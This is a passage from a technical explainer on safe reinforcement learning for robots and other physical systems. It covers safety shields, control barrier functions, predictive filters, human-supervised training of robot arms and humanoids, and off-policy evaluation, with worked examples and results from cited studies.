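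Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-litre hot water tank as an example. The learner operates the inlet valve and tries to save energy, without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, and up to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. If nobody is drawing water, opening the valve could therefore add 6 litres before the learner can close it, so the shield blocks the learner from opening it when the level is above 93 litres.

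The computer finds such limits by treating the problem as a game in which an opponent chooses the flows, within the range the model allows, and the controller chooses the valve setting. The shield permits only actions after which the controller can still keep every rule, whatever the opponent does. The game for the tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can wait for the learner to propose an action and replace it if it is unsafe. The second method also works with a finished policy that can't be retrained. In a simulated driving task, a car with a shield never hit a wall, while an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The size of the game solved to build the shield depends on the rules and the simplified model, so the learner can be as complicated as its designer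 likes. But for a walking robot, whose risk of falling depends on many joints at once, it is hard to find a simplified model that is both small and accurate.

### How fast a safety margin may shrink

*Control barrier functions* are better suited to continuous movement. The engineer defines a safety margin h(q) for each position q, which is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the edge of the danger. The filter accepts a velocity v only if

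$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \nabla h(q)^{\top} v \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(q)$$

The gradient ∇h points in the direction in which the margin grows fastest. The margin may shrink no faster than α times its current size, so the robot has to slow down as the margin gets smaller.

For a robot approaching a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s when it is 0.5 m away, and 0.2 m/s when it is 0.2 m away. A robot that starts at 0.5 m and always moves at the limit is 18 cm from the wall after one second and 2.5 cm after three, and in theory it never reaches the wall.

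Suppose that at 0.5 m the learner proposes to move at 0.8 m/s towards the wall and 0.3 m/s along it. The filter reduces the first speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the second unchanged. When there is a single barrier, a short formula gives the nearest acceptable velocity for any proposal that fails the test:

$$v_{\text{safe}} = v + \frac{-\alpha h - \nabla h^{\top} v}{\lVert \nabla h \rVert^2}\, \nabla h$$

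*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to filter the actions of thousands of simulated robots at once without solving an optimization problem for each robot.

A larger α lets the robot approach faster, but this is safe only if the robot can brake hard enough. A robot moving at the limit has to decelerate at α times its speed. With α = 4, a robot moving at 2 m/s when it is 0.5 m from the wall has to brake at 8 m/s². On the floor from the stopping example, with a friction coefficient of 0.4, it can brake at only about 3.9 m/s². It needs 0.51 m to stop, so it hits the wall even though the filter never approved a speed above the limit. The design of a barrier filter therefore has to account for braking strength, as well as where the hazards are and how each command changes the distance to them.

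### Keeping a way to stop

A *predictive filter* deals with limited brakes by planning ahead. Before it accepts a proposed action, it searches for further actions that would bring the system safely to a state it can hold indefinitely, such as a hover. If it finds them, the system carries out only the proposed action, and the filter then plans again. If the filter rejects the learner's next proposal, the system can still follow the rest of the previous plan.

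Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested such a filter on a small quadrotor, the Crazyflie 2.0. In simulation, the filter planned 0.4 seconds ahead (20 steps at 50 steps a second). It requires a model of the drone, a limit on the model's error, and a final region where a known controller can keep the drone safe. The filter has to find a plan that works for every error within the limit, so a less accurate model leaves the learner with less freedom.

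Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use recovery plans to construct a barrier function that accounts for how strong the system's motor is. They test it on a simulated pendulum that must stay within about 151 degrees of upright and below a speed limit. The motor is weak, so when the pendulum is swinging outwards near the edge of its range, it may be impossible to stop in time, even though it has not yet broken either limit.

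The method starts with two hand-designed backup policies, one that can hold the pendulum upright and one that can hold it horizontal. A state counts as safe if, in a simulation that starts there, one of these policies keeps the pendulum within its limits and brings it close to a position the policy can hold. The barrier function comes from these simulations, so the filter slows the pendulum before it reaches a state from which no backup policy could recover.

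With only two backup policies, the safe set was small and excluded the angle at which the learner would earn the most reward, about 46 degrees from upright. Rabiee and Safari therefore trained a neural network as a third backup policy, to recover from more states. The network can perform very badly at first without endangering the pendulum, because it enlarges the safe set only where its simulated recoveries succeed.

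After 100 episodes, the safe set had grown considerably and included the best angle. The learner earned more reward than it did with two backup policies, and neither version broke a limit during training. The same learning algorithm without a filter broke the limits repeatedly. But the method's safety guarantee requires an exact model with no random disturbances, and a pendulum's state has only two quantities.

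When engineers have neither a barrier function nor a model suitable for planning, they can use a *recovery policy*, trained only to avoid failure, and a network trained to estimate risk. The recovery policy takes over when the estimated risk is too high. The network has to learn from failures, so this training usually happens in simulation. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a filter of this kind on a simulated car. In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or a wall, and in the other it had to drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. Calculating exactly which states are recoverable is practical only for systems with up to about six continuous quantities. The car's observations had more than 40, so its risk estimate could only be approximate.

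In five runs of each task, the filter led to fewer violations than CPO or a standard algorithm that ended the episode after each violation, but it did not prevent them all. Oh and colleagues also tested a filter that did not use the risk estimate. Instead, it simulated the proposed action followed by the recovery policy, and accepted the action only if the car stopped safely. This filter had no violations in any run, which suggests that the recovery policy was good enough and that the errors came from the risk estimate. But the simulation has to predict the car's movements correctly, which is much easier when the car is itself simulated.

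### What the learner learns behind a filter

A filter affects what the agent learns from each step. Suppose the agent proposes to approach a wall at 0.8 m/s and the filter reduces this to 0.5 m/s. The engineer has to decide which speed to record as the action alongside the result.

On-policy algorithms such as PPO adjust the probabilities of actions that the current policy chose, so they have to record the action the policy proposed, even when the filter replaces it. The filter effectively becomes part of the environment, where driving at a wall leads to a gentle approach. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that another controller chose, so they can record the executed action instead and treat the filter's corrections as expert demonstrations.

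Recording the proposed action instead of the one actually taken can make the learner dependent on the filter. Proposals of 0.8 m/s and 5 m/s both lead to an approach at 0.5 m/s, so the learner has no reason to prefer the slower one. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing proposals that the shield rejects, but note that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. They say the shield has to stay on after training, with or without the punishment. In one of their grid tasks, the learner found the best route only without the punishment.

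Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the square of each correction. They trained the simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, then tested it with and without the filter. The maximum possible return was 250:

| Weight on the penalty | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
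| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the drone could hardly fly the course once the filter was removed. A penalty of 10 eliminated this dependence on average, although results without the filter varied much more between tests. Every controller in the comparison still broke the limits without the filter, and none did with it.

Adding a filter only after training can lower performance. A drone trained without a filter scored 222.1 when it flew without one but 200.2 when it flew with one, because it kept proposing manoeuvres that the filter had to correct. Repeated corrections can also cause *chattering*, in which the learner keeps pushing against a limit, the filter keeps correcting it, and the drone flies jerkily.

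### Does filtering make learning slower or worse?

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter need not reduce final performance. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which overrides an action only if it would take the system to a state from which safety can no longer be guaranteed. Such a filter lets through every safe action the learner proposes and blocks all others. The best policy the learner can find therefore earns as much as the best policy that is always safe, provided that the filter stays on.

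The theorem compares the agent with the best safe policy, so if the highest reward requires dangerous driving, the agent still has to give it up. Real filters also reject some safe actions, and the theorem does not limit how much reward is lost this way or how long learning takes. In the simulated car experiments, both filtered versions earned at least as much reward as the other methods, which is encouraging for filters that are good but imperfect.

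The effect on speed depends on what the engineer is counting. In the main drone simulation, the predictive filter made each training step about five times slower. But the drone needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200, partly because episodes no longer began in states where a violation was unavoidable. The filter therefore roughly doubled the computing time. On a real drone, where each step uses up flying time, needing fewer steps would matter more. It would also matter that filtered training broke the limits on about 0.2% of steps, compared with 83% for training with no filter and no penalty. (The second figure is so high partly because the figure of eight was slightly larger than the space the drone was allowed to use.)

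A filter can also slow learning by restricting movement too much near a boundary. This happened with ATACOM, which stands for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold". Instead of testing each proposal, ATACOM translates every action the learner could choose into a safe one. It writes a safety condition as k(s) ≤ 0 and adds the remaining room, μ:

$$k(s) + \mu = 0, \qquad \mu \ge 0$$

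The combinations of s and μ that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. A robot that moves along the surface cannot break the condition, because μ shrinks ever more slowly as it approaches zero. The command that the robot carries out has three parts:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = u_{\text{drift}} + u_{\text{err}} + B\,u$$

The first term cancels any movement towards danger that the robot would make without a command. The second returns the robot to the surface if an error has pushed it off. In the third, the matrix B turns the learner's action u into movement along the surface. Near a wall, B greatly reduces movement towards the wall but hardly affects movement alongside it.

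The original method also reduces movement away from a boundary, so a robot that has come close to one has difficulty leaving it, as Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their version, ATACOM-DC, first calculates whether an action would bring the robot closer to each boundary, and ignores the boundaries the robot would move away from.

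The comparison of the two versions used three simulated tasks, with 15 runs for each method. A KUKA robot arm and a simpler arm with three joints had to hit an air hockey puck into a goal, and a quadrotor had to follow a moving target around a large cylinder. ATACOM-DC learned faster on all three tasks and generally performed better at the end. The standard algorithm, without any safety layer, could not learn the KUKA task, so here the constraints helped the robot learn.

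Both versions had close to zero violations, but ATACOM-DC sometimes had more at the start of training, which matters for learning on a real machine. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) describes an air hockey experiment with the original ATACOM on a real robot, but Magliano and colleagues have so far tested the directional version only in simulation.

### Training with a filter and then removing it

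Yang and colleagues want the policy to learn to behave safely without help. They argue that a filter is hard to run on a real humanoid because the robot's estimates of its own position and movement are noisy. CBF-RL therefore uses the filter only during training in simulation, together with an extra term in the reward:

$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min\left(\nabla h^{\top} v + \alpha h,\; 0\right) + \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v - v_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

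The first part penalizes a proposal by the amount it breaks the barrier condition, and the rest penalizes the size of the correction. In the wall example, a proposal of 0.8 m/s exceeds the limit by 0.3 m/s, so the first part is −0.3. With σ = 0.5, the rest is also about −0.3. A proposal at or below 0.5 m/s has no penalty, so the learner now has an incentive to slow down before the filter forces it to.

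Yang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. They trained the policies in 4,096 parallel environments and measured success in 1,000 random test worlds:

| Used in training | Success with the filter on | Success with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Extra reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
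| Filter and extra reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the filter did worse without it than a policy trained with no safety measures. Adding the extra reward removed most of this dependence. But once the filter was off, the combined method was less than one percentage point better than the extra reward alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Its advantage was clearer when random disturbances affected the robot's movement (91.7% against 87.6%). Removing the filter also raised the combined method's failure rate from 1% to about 7%, so even the best policy had learned only part of what the filter did.

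They then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran it without a filter or any further training. For obstacle avoidance, the margin h was the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle. The real robot changed speed and direction to avoid obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. For stairs, h was the distance between the swinging foot and the front of the next step. The robot could not see the stairs and had to judge them from its joints and movements. It climbed steps 30 cm high, but with a policy trained without the filter and extra reward, it caught its feet and stumbled. It also climbed outdoor concrete stairs of differing roughness, with steps of 14 and 15 cm.

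Yang and colleagues do not give the number of trials, so these demonstrations cannot show how often the robot would fail. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recommend keeping the filter, because removing it eliminates the safety guarantee and may reduce performance. The two teams are solving somewhat different problems. The G1 had finished learning before it reached the real stairs, so a policy that had learned safe behavior may have been enough. A robot that continues to explore will try actions outside what it has learned, so it needs something that can stop it.

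### Where filters fail

A filter relies on its model of the system, and the model may be wrong. If the water tank's valve could let in 3 litres a second instead of 2, opening it at level 93 could cause an overflow. The shield would also permit every action once it observed something its model had ruled out, because the underlying game counts such an observation as a win for the controller. This is consistent with the proof by Alshiekh and colleagues, which guarantees safety only when the model is correct, but an engineer would be wise to add a separate rule that shuts the valve.

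Predictive filters have a similar problem with the limit on model error. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues prepared their filter for the real Crazyflie, the largest error they measured was 0.127. Planning for an error that large would have severely restricted the drone. They treated the largest errors as outliers and used 0.052, the average plus three standard deviations. During training for these flights in a more realistic simulation with added noise, the filtered drones broke the limits on about 3% to 12% of steps. That was much better than the 48% without a filter or penalty, but much worse than the 0.2% in the simpler simulation. The KUKA arm also had small violations during its fastest movements, because the model left out its motor torques and low-level controller.

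A filter can still be useful when its model has errors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* proves that, under disturbances, ATACOM keeps constraint violations within a bound. Whether that bound is small enough depends on the hazard. A robot arm can cross a line on a table by a centimetre without doing any damage, but it could injure someone if it went a centimetre past the edge of their hand.

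Delay is dangerous because the robot keeps moving between checks. With α = 4, a robot 0.5 m from a wall is allowed to approach at 2 m/s. At that speed it hits the wall in 0.25 seconds, so a check 0.3 seconds later comes too late. Yang and colleagues consider steps of up to about 0.01 seconds short enough for the barrier condition to work in a simulator. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025), which adds ATACOM to large pretrained robot policies, notes that the safety layer may have to run faster than the policy because the robot's state can change between actions.

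A filter can protect only against obstacles it has data on. That system covers critical parts of the robot with imaginary spheres and calculates the distance from each sphere to a hazard. The G1 used a depth camera to find obstacles and treated each as a cylinder. If the camera misses a glass door, the filter will let the robot hit it at full speed, even if the distance calculation is perfect.

Sometimes no acceptable action is left. The robot in the stopping example needs 0.71 m to stop from 2 m/s, including its motor delay, so braking cannot prevent a collision if someone steps out half a metre ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) separates the part of the state that the robot controls, such as its joints, from the part it does not. A filter can change only the first part, so it must leave enough room for sudden changes in the second. Several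 hazards at once can also rule out every acceptable action. According to Magliano and colleagues, in many practical cases ATACOM needs at least as many independent controls as there are boundaries to respect at that moment. A robot with two controls might therefore cope with a corner but not a corner and an approaching person.

Engineers have to decide in advance what the filter should do when no available action satisfies every limit. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let their filter exceed a limit at a high penalty, so that it could always find some action. This seems better than a filter that returns no action while the drone is in the air, but it means the limits are no longer absolute.

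Like a safety budget, a filter protects only against harms that someone has specified. The G1's barrier for stairs measures only how close the swinging foot is to the front of the next stair, so it would let the robot step on a child's hand.

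## Learning on the machine itself

A robot that learns on real hardware will sometimes hit things even with a good filter, and somebody has to put the parts back and start again. The expected damage from a training session is roughly

$$\text{expected damage} = N \times p \times h$$

where N is the number of trials, p is the chance that a trial goes wrong and h is the average harm when it does. Safety proofs mostly concern p. People who train robots on hardware work on all three, often with quite simple measures. Showing the robot how to do the task reduces N, a person ready to take over reduces p, and a soft controller reduces h.

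### A session with a robot arm

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes such sessions in unusual detail. Its system, HIL-SERL, trains robot arms on tasks such as pushing a memory card into a computer motherboard. Each policy starts with only a pretrained network for processing images and learns everything else on the real arm.

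A person first steers the arm with a SpaceMouse, a knob that controls movement in every direction. In about five minutes, this produces roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, and the team trains a classifier that uses camera images to tell them apart. The classifier supplies the reward, which is positive when the task is complete and zero otherwise. Next, the person performs the task 20 to 30 times, and the system stores these demonstrations.

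The arm then practises. For the memory card, it receives 10 commands a second, and each attempt lasts at most 10 seconds. A scripted movement returns the arm to a starting position, which varies by a few centimetres. When the arm gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from, the operator takes over with the SpaceMouse, corrects it and lets go. The system keeps one store of demonstrations and another of the arm's own experience. It adds the corrections to both, and every update draws equally on the two. Good examples therefore remain a large part of the training data even when most attempts fail.

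The arm needed human help to learn, and demonstrations alone were not always enough. Without demonstrations or corrections, the success rate was zero on all three tasks that Luo and colleagues used for this comparison. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it was 100% for flipping an object in a pan, 48% for the memory card and zero for fitting a car dashboard. Without help, the arm would have made many more attempts, each with some risk, and might still have learned nothing.

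The operator can also help too much. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task, because the algorithm then overestimates how promising the arm's situation was before the takeover. They recommend making specific corrections and otherwise letting the arm explore. They report that the share of time under human control fell to zero as training went on, but they don't report the number of takeovers, so it's hard to work out how often the operator prevented an accident.

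All 12 policies succeeded in 100 out of 100 test trials. Eleven took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, and the twelfth, which fits a timing belt over pulleys with two arms, took 6 hours. Policies that only imitated people succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. On ten of the tasks, the imitation policies had received about as many demonstrations and corrections as the others, so the advantage came from practising for a reward. The policies that practised were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6 for the imitation policies.

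A perfect score in 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The tests were also narrow, since Luo and colleagues varied positions by only a few centimetres and did not try unstructured environments. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticizes this line of work for using reinforcement learning for the whole task. If a conventional program moved the arm to the slot and learning handled only the insertion, the arm would have less to explore.

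The training times also include a lot of waiting and resetting. The memory-card policy learned from 32,000 steps, which take about 53 minutes at 10 steps a second, but the session lasted 90 minutes because of scripted movements, planned stops and computing. The timing-belt task took 108,000 steps in attempts of at most 200 steps each, so a person reset the belt by hand between at least 540 attempts.

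### Softer contact and smaller movements

The earlier epsilon-greedy example had a risk of one damaging event per thousand steps. At that rate, the memory-card session would have caused about 32 damaging events. Luo and colleagues say that training did not damage the motherboard's delicate components, and the computer started up after the arm had assembled it.

Part of the credit probably belongs to the controller between the policy and the motors. In most of the tasks the policy does not set the motor forces directly. It moves a target for the hand, and an *impedance controller* pulls the hand towards the target as a spring would. Ignoring damping, the force is

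$$F = K\,(x_{\text{target}} - x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad |F| \le K\,\Delta_{\max}$$

where K is the stiffness of the spring and Δ_max is the furthest the target may be from the hand. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 5 mm, the hand pushes with at most 5 newtons, however bad the policy's command. A fast collision can briefly produce more, because the arm has mass. In their survey of contact-rich tasks, Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend also limiting how quickly the force rises and the total push over time. HIL-SERL's policies for dynamic tasks, such as flipping the object in the pan, do command forces directly, so the spring does not protect them in the same way.

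A small workspace also helps, because the arm can't reach most of the things it might break and has fewer useless movements to try. For plug insertion, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, kept the hand within 3 cm sideways of its starting position and let it descend up to 16 cm and tilt up to about half a degree in any direction.

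Exploration noise needs care as well. If the noise in each command is independent of the last, a motor may have to change direction many times a second, which heats it and wears its gears. An engineer can make the noise smoother by carrying most of it over to the next step:

$$\epsilon_{t+1} = \rho\,\epsilon_t + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\xi_t$$

Here ξ_t is fresh noise with standard deviation σ, and ρ is the fraction carried over. The noise ε also has standard deviation σ, so the robot explores as widely as with independent noise, but the typical change from one command to the next is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0 this is 1.41σ, and with ρ = 0.95 it is 0.32σ. The disadvantage is that a push in a bad direction lasts longer, so smooth noise protects the gears better than it protects nearby people and objects.

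### Replacing the supervisor with one demonstration

HIL-SERL needs somebody to watch the arm throughout training. Liu and colleagues studied when operators intervene, then wrote rules for intervening automatically. Their system, AutoSERL, uses a single recorded demonstration, on which a person marks a safe point to retreat to and a point where the held object is in stable contact with its target.

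During practice, a window moves forward along the recorded path. If the hand strays more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, the system guides it back to within 5 mm, unless that would mean going backwards. If the hand makes almost no progress for 20 steps near the target, the system treats it as stuck, moves it to the safe point and replays the recording up to the contact point. After a successful attempt with fewer than 10 interventions, the system stops intervening.

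Liu and colleagues compared the training time needed for 50 successes in 50 tests. They also trained SERL, an earlier system with 20 demonstrations but no interventions, for as long as AutoSERL:

| Task | AutoSERL, minutes | HIL-SERL, minutes | SERL's successes out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB connector | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| Insert a plug | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 | 60 | 6 |
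| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 | 0 |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 | 70 | 0 |
| Open a drawer | 45 | 45 | 0 |

On the plug task, the learned policy needed 54 steps where the demonstration took 99, so the robot did more than copy the recording. But this comparison used fixed starting positions for the objects, which suits a system that guides the robot along one recorded path. When the plug's starting position varied by up to 3 cm, AutoSERL still did better than SERL, with the interventions left on throughout training. People also had to label successes by hand, so training was not fully unattended.

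Some of the rules made performance worse when used without the others. When Liu and colleagues kept the guidance but removed the recovery rule, the robot did worse than SERL with no guidance, apparently because the guidance led it into positions where it got stuck. On the drawer task, performance eventually declined if the guidance never switched off. Like SOOPER's fallback policy, the rules take control away from the learner, but they are based only on position and progress, not on an estimate of harm. A hand that crushed the object while following the path would therefore not trigger an intervention. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single recording can't show how to recover from every kind of failure.

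### Robots that fall over

Walking robots can fall, unlike an arm bolted to a table. Most early experiments in learning to walk on hardware used four-legged robots. In 2018, Haarnoja and colleagues trained a small one, the Minitaur, to walk in about two hours. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), Ha and colleagues reduced the need for manual resets by having the robot learn to walk in several directions, so that it could practise walking back when it neared the edge of its space. Two projects from 2022 were faster. Smith and colleagues' *A Walk in the Park* reported learning to walk in 20 minutes, and the robot in *DayDreamer* took about an hour to learn to roll off its back, stand up and walk. Most of its practice took place in a learned model, much as in SOOPER.

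These robots are low and stable, and a fall usually does little damage. But Hu, Shi and colleagues point out in *Robot Trains Robot* (2025) that any early mistake by a humanoid risks a fall or broken hardware. Laboratories often hang humanoids from a fixed frame to protect them, but the frame drags the robot about and restricts what it can try.

Hu and colleagues replaced the frame with a robot arm. Four elastic ropes connect the arm to the shoulders of ToddlerBot, a humanoid that is 56 cm tall, weighs 3.4 kg and costs less than $6,000. The arm measures the pull on the ropes and moves with ToddlerBot, which walks on a treadmill. If the robot leans too far or pulls hard to one side, the arm lifts it and sets it up for another attempt. The ropes reduce the harm from a fall, and the automatic reset saves labour.

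The policy had already trained in 1,000 simulated environments with varied physics. It also takes as input z, a short list of numbers that describes how the robot and its surroundings behave. On the real robot, learning changes only z, which keeps the robot close to behaviour that worked in some version of the simulator. When Hu and colleagues let the whole policy change instead, its performance improved at first and then quickly collapsed.

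Twenty minutes of training on the treadmill roughly doubled the robot's walking speed compared with the policy straight from the simulator. At a fixed speed of 0.15 m/s, the average vertical force on the arm fell from about 3.7 newtons to 1.0. The robot weighs about 33 newtons, so the share of its weight carried by the ropes fell from around a tenth to about 3%.

The way the arm supported the robot made a large difference. The arm gradually descended by 2 cm during training, until it gave almost no support. When the arm stayed high throughout, the robot learned quickly but relied on the ropes, and it did badly once the arm was lower. The robot kept falling and learned slowly if the arm was low from the start. An arm that stayed still dragged the robot backwards. The robot's reliance on the ropes resembles that of a drone that trains behind a safety filter and then can't fly without it.

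In a second task, the humanoid learned to swing itself back and forth while hanging from the ropes. The learning took 15 minutes and used no simulation. Hu and colleagues chose this task because ropes are hard to simulate.

ToddlerBot's small size makes it safer to train, and the researchers chose it partly so that training could run unattended. The arm that holds it could not hold a full-size humanoid. The researchers suggest using an industrial arm or a crane instead. Some industrial arms can lift 600 kg, but nobody has yet shown that the method works at that scale. A much heavier robot could also hurt a person or break the equipment holding it.

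### Practising in batches

The robotics company Physical Intelligence trains larger models on longer jobs. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, RECAP. The policy is a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It has already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot.

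The robots then practise with the policy fixed. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes. After collecting a batch, the company trains a second network to predict how many steps remain until success, and uses its predictions to judge each action. With a reward of −1 per step, the *advantage* of what the robot did over N steps is

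$$A = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where V is minus the predicted number of steps remaining and o is what the robot observes. Suppose the network predicts 300 remaining steps, and 10 steps later it predicts 280. The robot has made 20 steps' worth of progress in 10, so A = −10 − 280 + 300 = 10. The system marks actions with a high enough advantage as positive and the others as negative, and always marks human corrections as positive. The policy trains on all of them with the marks attached. When it runs, it receives the positive mark and so produces the better kind of action.

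Working in batches has a safety benefit, though Amin and colleagues chose it for convenience. The policy can't change while a robot is running, so the company could test each version before using it for the next batch. The method also explores very little. They call its exploration "largely greedy", with new behaviour coming only from the policy's randomness and human corrections. That seems sensible when the starting policy is already fairly good, but it makes the robot unlikely to discover a very different way of doing the job.

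For folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without any human corrections raised the number of successes per hour by 50%. Assembling cardboard boxes took two rounds, each with 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round and doubled by the end of the second, with about 90% success at folding and labelling within the time limit. On espresso making and a harder laundry task, practice roughly halved the failure rate. In a narrower test, two rounds of 600 attempts taught the robot to stop folding a shirt with its collar face down, and it then succeeded 97% of the time. These are the company's own results, and people still had to reset the scene and label the attempts.

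### A plant that cannot be reset

A building's cooling system can't return to a starting state after a bad decision, and the weather and the number of people inside keep changing. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (DeepMind and Google, 2022) describes live experiments at two commercial sites with Trane Technologies, which supplies building controls. The learned controllers saved about 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other.

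The researchers found it difficult to learn from existing records, keep within the operating limits and measure the savings. If a plant has run for years under one controller, its records mostly cover the settings that controller used, so the agent has little information about others. Measuring the savings is hard because cool weather can also lower the bill, so a fair test has to run the old and new controllers in similar conditions.

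Cooling is nevertheless a forgiving place to learn. A building warms slowly, so the usual controller has time to take over, and a slightly warm office does little harm. When a humanoid robot falls, a backup controller doesn't have that time, and the harm is more serious. Results from two sites are also limited evidence about cooling plants in general.

### What happens to the broken parts

These studies report little about damage. Amin and colleagues measure success rates and successful tasks per hour. HIL-SERL's main measures are success, speed and the share of human control, while Hu and colleagues measure reward, tilt and the force on the arm. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which compares four methods of learning with human corrections on five tasks, assesses online learning by autonomous success, human intervention and efficiency. Amin and colleagues' robots evidently needed some repair, since the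 paper thanks technicians "for robot maintenance and repair".

Failure rates don't measure harm, because they count harmless failures together with harmful ones, as they did for the humanoid that fetched a bowl. Most failures in box assembly were timeouts, so a policy could halve its failures by working faster and still break just as many things.

Even a truthful report of no damage is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. HIL-SERL's 12 policies trained for about 24 hours in total. If nothing broke in that time, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one breakage every eight hours, which would be unacceptable in a factory. The published training times also may not include abandoned sessions, and a session is more likely to be abandoned if the gripper breaks.

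Without counts of breakages, nobody can tell which precautions are worth taking. A laboratory might manage with less supervision if soft control prevented most of the damage in HIL-SERL, but if the operator prevented it, AutoSERL's rules would need much more testing before anyone left the robot alone. Missing failure data also affects simulation. Zhang and colleagues note that data on failed contact and near misses are scarce, and the ANYmal audit showed what happens when a learned simulator's training data contain no falls.

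Repairs also change what the robot has to learn. A worn gear has more play than a new one, so after a replacement, some of the recorded experience no longer matches how the robot moves. This may hardly matter in sessions of an hour or two, but it could over months.

### Should robots learn on hardware at all?

Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, argues that robots mostly should not learn on the physical machine. He expects robotics to follow language models, which first learned by imitating huge amounts of text and then improved through reinforcement learning in artificial environments. Robot companies are still scaling up imitation and fixing mistakes with human corrections, and he thinks it is untenable for people to correct a model on every new task until it is reliable. He has "a high degree of confidence" that the winning approach will be to reconstruct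 real situations in a conventional physics simulator, train there and then return to the real robot.

Hu and colleagues, by contrast, say that learning in the real world is arguably the most effective way to get the best performance, because it avoids the sim-to-real gap. Amin and colleagues also want robots to correct the mistakes they make in use. A robot that stops learning at deployment will repeat any mistake it learned in simulation until somebody notices and retrains it.

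Vedder's argument about labour is strong. HIL-SERL trains every task from scratch, with a person present for hours. The box-assembly robots made 1,920 attempts, which at five minutes each would take 160 hours of robot time for one job. AutoSERL needs much less supervision, but it still needs a new recording for each task and someone to label successes. None of these methods looks likely to scale to thousands of household jobs.

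His objection applies less well to robots that learn from their own practice than to those that only copy corrections. The T-shirt policy improved without any corrections, and HIL-SERL did far better than imitation trained on similar human help. The comparison with language models also needs care, because a mathematics problem in training is the same kind of object as one in use, whereas a simulated cardboard box can differ from a real one in a way that makes the robot drop it. Several successes on hardware involve cloth, cardboard, liquids or a flexible belt, which are among the hardest things to simulate.

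The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Vedder's approach starts from the real world, so engineers could use a failure on a real robot to correct the simulator. Hu and colleagues did nearly all their training for walking in simulation and used the real robot for the last 20 minutes. For a policy that already works fairly well, a short period of practice on hardware seems worth its risks when the robot is light or its controller is soft, and when training can change only a few things about its behaviour. The case is much weaker for a full-size humanoid learning to walk. ToddlerBot weighs 3.4 kg, so its results are weak evidence of what a robot ten or twenty times heavier would break while it learned.

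## Testing on records and going live in stages

The first run of a new policy on a real system is an experiment, whether the policy learned on that system, in a simulator or from old data. Before the run, engineers can use existing records to estimate how well the policy will do. Once it is running, they can restrict it to actions that would do little damage, and relax the restrictions as evidence accumulates.

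### Reweighting old records

*Off-policy evaluation* uses records of one policy's decisions to estimate how a new policy would perform. The basic method, importance weighting, gives more weight to records that the new policy would have been more likely to produce than the old one.

Suppose a warehouse robot has taken route A on 80% of its trips and route B on the other 20%. Trips by route A earn an average reward of 1 and trips by route B earn 2, so the old policy averages 1.2. The new policy would take A on 20% of trips and B on 80%. Each record of A therefore gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each record of B gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. The weighted average is

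$$0.8 \times 0.25 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 4 \times 2 = 1.8$$

which is what the new policy would earn, although the robot has never run it.

Most episodes contain many decisions, so the weight of a record is a product of such ratios:

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

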